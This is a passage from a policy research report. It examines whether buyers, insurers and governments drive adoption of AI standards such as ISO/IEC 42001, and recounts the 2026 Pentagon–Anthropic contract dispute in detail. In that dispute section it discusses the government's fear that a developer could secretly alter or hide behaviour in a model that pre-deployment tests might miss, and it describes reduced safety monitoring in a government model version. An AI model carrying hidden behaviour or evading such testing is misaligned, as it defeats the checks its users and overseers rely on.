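The EU's decision to postpone part of the Act provides a rough test of whether companies were certifying mainly to meet its deadline. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of them to December 2027, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026). By late June 2026, Crowe's *Meeting Global AI Governance Expectations with ISO 42001* (2026) described the new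 date as set. If the deadline had been the main reason to certify, certifications should have slowed.

Companies continued to get certified after the proposal. Grammarly (2025) and Abnormal AI's *Pioneering Responsible AI* (2025) had already announced certificates, and Drata (Weiskirch, 2025) and ServiceNow followed in the month after it. Oracle received its certificate in May 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Oracle and AWS Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Governance*. Ontra (2026), which sells AI tools to private investment firms, announced one in June, and Suprema's came in July. In August, Holistic AI's *Trust Center* listed an ISO/IEC 42001 audit as scheduled.

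Certifiers also kept entering the market. DQS and BSI (2026) gained American accreditation in February and March, and Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* page announced an Italian accreditation in July. These firms evidently expected customers when they applied, which would have been months earlier.

The dates cannot rule out a slowdown. Singh estimates that certification takes 6 to 18 months, so a company that announced a certificate in July 2026 probably started between January 2025 and January 2026, before the delay was certain. If 30 companies started preparing each month, each took a year, and the number starting fell to 20 in July 2026, there would still be 30 new certificates a month until July 2027. A handful of press releases would not reveal a drop of that size anyway, especially since companies seldom announce that they have abandoned the attempt.

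Some buyers may not have reacted to the delay. Singh's essay, dated 4 September 2026, still treats the August deadline as if it were in force. A supplier whose customers also believe this would face the same questions as before.

The test is weak for frontier developers. Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had certificates before the Commission proposed the delay, and OpenAI gives no date for its certificate. The delay also left in place the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025 and apply directly to these companies. A developer that had certified with those duties in mind would have had no reason to change course.

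Management-system certificates normally run for three years, so those of AWS and Google should come up for renewal in late 2027, just as the postponed duties begin. Renewals will therefore also fail to show whether companies sought certificates because they expected the law. A better test would compare application companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe with similar companies that do not. If the number of new certificates fell in the first group during 2027 and kept rising in the second, it would be more likely that the earlier growth came from companies expecting the law.

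## Surveys and interviews with AI buyers and suppliers

Interviews with people who buy and sell AI can help show whether a customer asked for a certificate or ever read it, which the date on the certificate does not show. Researchers have interviewed some of these people, mostly in and around US local government. Surveys cover many more companies, but they usually measure what respondents prefer or plan, and a buyer who plans to demand a certificate may drop the demand if the supplier refuses.

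### How cities buy AI

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025, first released in November 2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. The evidence is early. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in the month the interviews began, so few cities would have known to ask for it. The sample also leans towards large cities, and smaller ones probably have even less bargaining power.

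In a formal purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals, employees score the bids, and the winner signs a contract. One procurement specialist showed the researchers how ten colleagues rated each bidder from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan. A city could easily add a line to that scorecard for an AI certificate. However, Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI in other ways:

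- An employee pays for a cheap tool with a city purchasing card, because the price is below the threshold for competitive bidding.
- An employee signs up for a free tool, or a company or university donates one.
- The city adopts a contract that another government negotiated, often without changing the terms.

"Most" is based on interviewees' accounts, since nobody counted the purchases, but small ones clearly escape review. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an IT leader had trouble finding out about cheap purchases before departments made them.

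A standard in a city's tender template has no effect on purchases that never go to tender. This makes frontier developers particularly hard to reach. The study's examples of tools below the threshold include ChatGPT. A city that subscribes to it becomes a direct customer of OpenAI, but accepts the company's terms without negotiation.

Three of the cities had set up separate AI reviews, which could also cover free tools. A review's effect depended on the reviewer's authority. In one city, a supplier told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". City policy made the review compulsory and that answer unacceptable, so the director refused to buy. In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not stop it, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

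Some suppliers cooperated. One drone company was open about its product's limitations, which helped the city avoid using the drones where they were inaccurate. But the researchers heard many more stories of suppliers refusing to cooperate, for example by not saying whether they would train models on a city's data or how accuracy differed between demographic groups. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Other cities could not switch off new AI features in software they depended on.

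Even when suppliers answered in full, buyers often could not make much use of the answer. Jennifer (a pseudonym), a privacy manager, said her department asked suppliers for accuracy measures but did not know which values were good enough. Participants wanted someone else to vet the systems for them, for instance through a certification programme. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not solve Jennifer's problem, because suppliers choose their own thresholds under that standard. She needs a standard that sets the thresholds for each kind of use.

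Other employees did not know what to ask. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier how often it might give false information. A published standard could help inexperienced buyers even if nobody required it, because it would give them a list of questions.

### When suppliers describe their own products

The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, has written such a list. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about how they built and tested a system, and some of the cities in the first study borrowed from it. Three members of that study's research team later worked on *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 39 completed FactSheets and draws on interviews with nine suppliers and ten people from public bodies. Two researchers scored the FactSheet answers from 1 to 3, using criteria from the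 Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Subject | Result across 39 FactSheets | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | 16 got the top score | A tool that supports permit applications |
| Training data | 22 got the lowest score | "tens of thousands of images" |
| Performance | 21 reported no results | A named metric with no number, as in 18 of the 21 |

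The numbers suppliers did report were hard to interpret. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is meaningless to a buyer who does not know what the test contained. No supplier reported a test on a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products. Some suppliers reported business benefits instead, such as a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time.

These suppliers may be more forthcoming than most, because they chose to deal with a coalition that asks for disclosure. The coalition reviews FactSheets mainly for completeness, so a vague answer can pass.

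Suppliers had understandable reasons to be vague. The coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry, and suppliers treated theirs as advertising. They also feared that public records laws would expose technical details to competitors. Many also did not know the answers, since a company that builds on someone else's model often cannot find out what data the developer used.

A standard that relies on self-reporting is therefore likely to produce good descriptions of a product's purpose but poor evidence of how well it works. Narrower questions would help, because a supplier that must name the test, the data and the score has less room for marketing language. But they would not give an application company access to the developer's records or show whether the score is true.

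Kuehnert and colleagues found that public bodies often rely on ISO certificates or a SOC 2 report (an auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data) as a sign that a supplier is competently run. This is some of the better evidence that certificates matter to buyers, because it comes from interviews about real purchases. But relying on certificates is risky, because an official with 20 minutes to spare may check that one exists and never look at its scope. The researchers note that no comparable certificates exist for a model's behaviour or bias. AIUC-1's adversarial tests now fill part of that gap for agents.

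The FactSheets were more useful as the start of a conversation. One official said a supplier gave honest, imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend that cities follow up on the answers and combine them with audits or pilots. This is good advice for a city with a privacy team, but a lone, overworked IT director will probably file the FactSheet without following up.

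### What businesses say about AI insurance

The best-known survey of demand for AI insurance comes from the insurance industry. *Nine in ten businesses show interest in insurance cover for Gen AI* (Geneva Association, 2025) reports on a survey of 600 people who handle corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. The full report (Geneva Association, 2025) calls them "decision-makers/influencers", so some of them can recommend a policy but not buy one.

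More than 90% of businesses surveyed were interested in insurance against the risks of generative AI. Two-thirds said they would pay premiums at least 10% higher to get it. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, more than half wanted cover for liability to customers and suppliers, but only 30% wanted it for damage to their reputation. Demand was highest in the US and China.

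Interest in insurance is easy to express because it doesn't commit a business to a price, a limit or a list of exclusions. Only 71% of the businesses surveyed used generative AI in at least one function. If that figure and the percentage interested in insurance both refer to all 600 respondents, at least 19% of the sample, or 114 businesses, were interested in insuring a technology they had not yet adopted.

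Wanting cover also does not mean accepting an insurer's conditions. A business that pays $100,000 a year for insurance and would accept a 10% increase is willing to pay $10,000 more. In *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* (stateofai.pages.dev), Brandon Sneider puts the cost of ISO/IEC 42001 certification for a mid-sized company at $30,000 to $80,000. If an insurer required a certificate as well as the extra premium, the business would face several times the $10,000 it had agreed to. Some of the 90% would still want the policy, but the published figures do not show how many.

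The survey is good evidence that businesses worry about AI losses and would consider insurance. An insurer that wanted to tie cover to a standard would have potential customers. So far, though, most insurers have responded to the same worries by withdrawing cover, as the record of exclusions shows.

### Which frameworks companies cite

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, includes survey results on what influences companies' responsible AI practices. Among respondents, 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% cited the NIST AI RMF. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still came first at 60%, down from 65% a year earlier. Respondents could evidently name several influences, since these figures add up to 129%.

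For a standard less than three years old, 36% is a high figure. It is the strongest survey evidence that companies know about ISO/IEC 42001, but much weaker evidence of how many follow it. Public tallies put the number of certified organisations worldwide at a few hundred, so influence must usually mean something short of certification. It could range from rebuilding risk assessments around the standard to borrowing a heading for a policy document.

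The survey classifies every influence as regulatory, so its figures do not distinguish companies whose customers asked for the standard from those preparing for a law.

Both standards were added in 2025, so there is no trend to report for either. The share of organisations that reported no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%, but changes to the questionnaire may explain part of the drop. If respondents had more options than the year before, fewer would have picked "none" even if nothing had changed in their companies.

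The share of surveyed businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. When asked about obstacles, 59% named gaps in knowledge and 48% named budgets. A standard with templates and training could reduce the knowledge gaps, but an expensive audit would strain budgets further.

### How often buyers ask for a certificate

No independent survey seems to have measured how often buyers require an AI certificate. The closest is a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations by the compliance company Ethisphere with SpeakUp and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. According to stateofai.pages.dev, 84% of the ethics and compliance teams were responsible for managing risks from suppliers and other third parties, but only 15% included AI clauses in their supplier codes of conduct. Only 14% had audited at least half of their suppliers.

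Fifteen per cent of 136 means that about 20 organisations had an AI clause in their code of conduct. Such a clause is much easier to add than a certification requirement, and it might only oblige the supplier to use AI responsibly. However, some of the other 116 organisations may have put AI terms in individual contracts or questionnaires. Ethisphere and its partners sell services to compliance teams, so they benefit from a finding that most teams have work to do.

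Sneider concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 is "emerging but not yet widely required", and that buyers usually accept alignment with a framework instead of a certificate. Most of the questionnaires banks use likewise refer to the standard without requiring it. Sneider also predicts that the 15% "who ask today" will become 70% who require evidence by 2027, but gives no calculation.

### Two figures with no traceable source

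Much higher figures circulate online. One claim is that 83% of procurement teams at Fortune 500 companies plan to require ISO/IEC 42001 alignment from technology suppliers by 2027.

Tarry Singh repeated the 83% figure in September 2026 and attributed it to "a 2026 Gartner survey", without giving a title, sample size or link. Sneider had used it six months earlier in *What Your Customers Are About to Ask You About AI*, on stateofai.pages.dev. A table there attributes the figure to a 2025 Gartner survey, but the list of sources attributes it to "multiple 2025 reports". The link there leads to a sales page for a Gartner tool that helps companies assess their suppliers' cybersecurity. That page contains no survey and doesn't mention 83% or ISO/IEC 42001.

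The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 101 procurement chiefs in January and February, but the results it announced concern their own departments. For example, only 36% were very confident that they could redesign jobs and processes around AI. The 83% figure could still come from a report that Gartner sells to subscribers, but it supports no conclusion about demand until someone produces that report.

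The second figure, from ISMS.online's *When Is ISO 42001 Certification Actually Required?*, is that buyers wrote ISO/IEC 42001 into more than 200 tenders in the first quarter of 2024. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, credits an article by PitchBook, a data provider best known for tracking private investment, but the article is not traceable and ISMS.online names none of the tenders. The same page gives a count of over 250 tenders for 2025, also credited to PitchBook.

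The timing makes the first count hard to believe. ISO and IEC published the standard only in December 2023, so buyers would have had about three months to read it, agree on a requirement and issue tenders. Hardly any supplier could have complied, since even Alibaba Cloud and AWS were not certified until later in 2024. Buyers could have named the standard as a goal, but ISMS.online describes explicit requirements and disqualified bidders.

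Several other links on the page carry a tag showing that they came from an OpenAI product, probably ChatGPT. Someone therefore seems to have used a chatbot to find some of the sources, and chatbots sometimes invent references. That is a reason to check every number on the page before repeating it. The PitchBook link has no such tag, so we still don't know where the figure of 200 came from. As with the 83%, we can't conclude anything from that figure.

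### Why plans and auditors' reports overstate demand

Even a well-documented survey of buyers' plans would probably overstate what they go on to do. Saying that they will require a certificate is easy and sounds responsible. Sticking to that requirement is harder when the best product has no certificate and a sales team wants it soon.

The person who answers a survey may not make the purchasing decision, either. Suppose 80% of buyers intend to require a certificate. If half of their AI purchases bypass formal review, and managers overrule the reviewers in half of the rest, the requirement will apply to only 20% of purchases. Both of those one-half shares are assumptions, but both problems came up in the city interviews.

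Consumers exaggerate in the same way. Sneider cites a December 2025 survey, commissioned by the software company Relyance AI, in which 57% of more than 1,000 Americans said they would stop using the products of a company that was not open about its AI. If people did this, secretive AI companies would be losing many customers. Sneider still uses the result to warn companies that sell to other businesses about lost revenue.

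Plans can also understate later demand. A bank that does not intend to ask for certificates may change its mind after an accident or a visit from its examiner. A survey taken beforehand could not measure that change.

A different problem with reports from auditors is that the companies they meet are not typical. For example, 50 of 1,000 AI suppliers might have a customer who demands a certificate. If 40 of those 50 contact an audit firm, and 60 of the other suppliers do so out of curiosity or caution, the firm would truthfully report that 40% of the companies it speaks to face such a demand, although only 5% of all the suppliers do.

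The audit firm A-LIGN predicts in *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* that the standard will be a basic expectation within two years. Its evidence is that suppliers' sales teams are getting more questions about AI, which is believable and fits the new questionnaires. But buyers can ask about AI without requiring a certificate, and A-LIGN earns money only if companies decide they need an audit.

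Singh writes more specifically that deals stalled in June 2026 because suppliers had no certificate. This may well be true of the deals Singh saw, but the essay names none of them. Auditors and advisers could provide much better evidence from their own files, such as the share of clients who came with a written demand from a customer, and how many of those customers bought anyway when the certificate was late.

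### Frontier developers are missing from the samples

None of these studies can show how frontier developers respond to buyers. Johnson and colleagues interviewed only city employees. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine suppliers, the largest of which had between 51 and 200 staff, and one of which was a single person. Several suppliers complained that the developers of their models would not disclose certain information, but the researchers did not interview those developers.

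A larger survey would not fix this. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all answered a survey of 600 companies, they would have made up 0.5% of the sample and barely affected the average. Surveys count each company equally, but one developer's decision can affect thousands of other companies.

Stanford HAI reports one measure of developers themselves, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on training data, computing resources and effects after release. A change in the companies or criteria could explain part of the fall. Even so, one would expect scores to rise if buyers' new questions were reaching developers and getting answers. But the index covers only public disclosure, and a developer may tell a large bank in confidence what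 it leaves out of its published reports.

Interviews with the people who negotiate for frontier developers would be more useful than another survey of buyers. A researcher could ask which safety terms customers requested in the past year, which ones the developer accepted, and whether any led the developer to change a test or a release date. Confidentiality agreements would prevent some answers, but even an anonymous count of requests and refusals would help show whether large buyers rarely ask for such terms or often ask and are refused.

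## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

Negotiations between frontier developers and their largest customers rarely become public, but one did in 2026 because it ended in court. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes emails between the two sides. The dispute is a good test of whether a government buyer can change a frontier developer's practice, since few customers are as large as the Pentagon or would push as hard.

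### The contract and the demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon authorised Claude under FedRAMP for the most sensitive unclassified work. A month later the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

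Claude Gov already came with fewer restrictions than the commercial product. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these bans.

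In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

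### From refusal to designation

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

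Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, afterwards wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

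### The reasons each side gave

The Pentagon's main argument was that the government, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations the military carries out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over those decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This concern is serious because a commander cannot plan an operation that depends on getting a supplier's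 approval in real time.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Anthropic defended the first ban by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. It defended the second by arguing that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

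Manufacturers routinely make the reliability argument, as when a ladder maker states the heaviest load a ladder can bear. The surveillance argument is more open to the Pentagon's objection, because it relies on a private contract to fill a gap that Congress left in the law.

The Pentagon also said it could not trust the model itself. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government backed away from this claim in court, where it did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a model after deployment. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

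The Pentagon and its cloud hosts test each new version of Claude before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. The worry is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Independent checks on how all developers train and secure their models would address the worry more directly than excluding one developer. One of the laws Hegseth used required him to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the District Court found nothing in the record about which alternatives the Pentagon had considered.

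### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The district court in California reviewed Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic and a designation under a 2010 procurement law. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed a second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

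Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the first group of measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

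Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, did not apply to Anthropic. The government's own words were important evidence, including Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

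On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats.

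On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

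### How much the Pentagon could take away

The contract gave the Pentagon very little leverage. Its $200 million value was a ceiling rather than a guaranteed sum, so it paid at most $100 million a year, or $50 million per half-year. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue for the first half of 2026. The Pentagon had more leverage when it signed, because the same $50 million would have been 4.3% of Anthropic's $1.16 billion revenue for the first half of 2025.

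The designation and the bans threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than the loss of the contract did. Anthropic estimated in court that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most that the contract could pay in a year. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was asking for an injunction. Lin blocked the measures within a month, before anyone could see their full effect.

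Events in the first weeks suggest that the threat was real. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

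A narrow ban can also lead contractors to drop a product from work the ban doesn't cover. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* reports that the government retreated in court from Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, and that by April the ban covered only contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work on certain sensitive systems. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor with both military and civilian clients may find it simpler to use one permitted model for all its work than to keep two models separate.

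Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections, Nolan reports. The Pentagon may therefore have given other customers more bargaining power. But they would most likely ask for protection against suddenly losing the model, not for compliance with an AI standard.

Anthropic knew about the threatened designation when it refused. In the earlier formula's terms, it judged that the expected loss, q × B, was smaller than C, the cost of giving in. If it expected to lose $2 billion and saw an even chance that the courts would allow this, it would have valued the two bans at more than $1 billion. Both figures are assumptions, and Anthropic may not have foreseen how far the government would go. Much of the cost of giving in would not appear in any budget. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits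 would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and a company that sells itself on safety could also lose staff and customers by abandoning them. Obtaining an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries no comparable risk, so a developer might do it for a much smaller customer.

### Purchasing power and legal power

An ordinary customer's main weapon is to stop buying. The government used several others.

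| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Could a private customer do this? | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Loses up to $100 million a year | Yes | Both sides agreed that the Pentagon may do this |
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Loses all federal customers | No | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic | Loses every customer that also works for the military | No | Lin struck it down |
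| Designation under the 2010 law | Cannot supply national security systems | No | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Cannot supply the Pentagon, directly or through contractors | No | D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin made a similar distinction when she called the measures "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power". The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used statute.

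Only the first row is evidence of what buyers can achieve without special legal powers, and it suggests that they can achieve little against a developer of this size. If the Pentagon had taken its business elsewhere, as Amodei offered to help it do, Anthropic would have lost a fraction of a percent of its revenue and kept its bans. The other four rows show threats that rely on state powers. Banks and insurers don't have these powers, and even with them the Pentagon did not get the term it wanted.

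### Whose terms changed

The Pentagon got Anthropic to change some of its terms. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had a looser usage policy than commercial customers and a version of Claude with weaker monitoring. During the negotiations, Anthropic offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Like the terms that large private customers negotiate, these concessions applied only to the customer that won them.

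All of these changes removed restrictions, and none came from a published AI standard. The "any lawful use" term was Hegseth's own policy, and GSA's first draft clause that March contained a similar licence. Anthropic already had ISO/IEC 42001 certification and government security authorisations, but neither protected it once the Pentagon wanted something they do not cover.

There is less evidence about other frontier developers. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on as "safety theater". A rival's angry memo is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work, and it cannot show whether OpenAI gave up an existing limit to get the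 contract.

The mention of a safety layer suggests a different approach. Anthropic wanted the contract to ban uses that it had no technical means of preventing. If OpenAI built limits into its software, they might still work under a contract that allows any lawful use, unless the Pentagon could insist on removing them. Hegseth's January order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Google and xAI will probably face the same demand in any new agreement. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, but their employers may see the matter differently.

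A buyer can more easily get a restriction removed when the developer has rivals, because a rival can agree to do without it at almost no cost. Extra testing would cost every developer money and might take time, so the Pentagon's experience is a poor guide to what would happen if it demanded a strict safety standard.

Public disputes are also a biased sample. If another developer quietly dropped a limit to keep a military contract, there would be no lawsuit and no court record of it. Anthropic was unusually well placed to refuse because it was growing fast and had made safety part of its identity, and a company with less money might have signed.

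Evidence of this kind may become rarer. The September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The next developer to object to a contract term may do so privately, and outsiders may never learn whether it kept its limit or accepted the term.

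## How earlier standards spread through contracts and insurance

Buyers and insurers have pushed older standards in cybersecurity, quality management and industrial safety for decades, and there is data on how some of those efforts turned out. This evidence is useful because AI standards are too new for good before-and-after studies of companies that adopt them, and one dispute between the Pentagon and a developer cannot show what buyers usually get from their suppliers.

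### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 and requires suppliers to hold its certificate for some public contracts. The scheme covers firewalls and four other basic kinds of protection against common attacks. DSIT, the government's technology department, describes two levels. For the ordinary certificate, a certifier verifies the company's self-assessment. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing of the company's systems.

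An official evaluation found that Cyber Essentials protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that also follow other standards, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page. Researchers carried out the evaluation in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*. The full report, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation*, relies partly on a survey, and companies that have paid for a certificate have some reason to rate the scheme favourably.

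Organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance than those without one, according to *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech marking the scheme's anniversary.

This does not prove that the scheme works, although the speech presents it as proof. Careful companies are more likely to certify, which could produce the same gap even if certification made no one safer. Small British organisations also get free insurance with their certificate. If the figure counts those policies, some holders may not have claimed because they forgot they were covered. Certification may still have a large effect, but the comparison cannot show how much of the 92% is due to it.

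*Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from the UK's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, describes a large wealth management company that asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to certify to Cyber Essentials Plus. Security incidents fell by around 80%. The company chose who should certify, so the result depends less on which businesses were keen to do so. However, there was no comparison group, and the NCSC promotes the scheme, so it is unlikely to publicise a failure. The company also had unusual power for a customer, because the businesses sell its products for a living.

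### The Pentagon's retreat from outside assessment

The US defence department has published much more about what happens when nobody checks compliance. Its contractors must protect sensitive unclassified information by meeting 110 security requirements from NIST. For years the department mostly took contractors' word that they met these requirements, as the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) acknowledges. Government assessors did verify some companies.

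The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined how well contractors protected sensitive information. Auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million but found only nine suitable to assess, mainly because the others' contracts had expired or did not involve such information on their own systems. All nine had deficiencies, in areas such as passwords, fixing known vulnerabilities and protecting data on removable media. The contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

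The failure rate among nine companies that auditors did not choose at random cannot be generalized to the whole industry. But CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports that a 2022 review found violations at all ten research contractors it examined. Self-reported scores can also be far too high. In January 2021 the contractor MORSE gave itself 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant put its score at −142 the following year, according to the Justice Department, and MORSE later paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

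The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which required contractors to show that they met the existing requirements. From November 2025, contractors had to record self-assessments to win certain contracts. From November 2026, many of them would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor, renewed every three years.

In July 2026 the department suspended that second stage. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that more than 100,000 companies needed an assessment. According to CSIS, there were only 92 approved assessment organisations by late 2025, so each would have had to complete more than one assessment every working day to cover all the companies in three years. GAO, Congress's audit office, had warned in March in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that the department had no documented plan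 for a shortage of assessors. A 2025 audit also found that the department had not effectively applied its own procedures for checking assessors' eligibility, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026).

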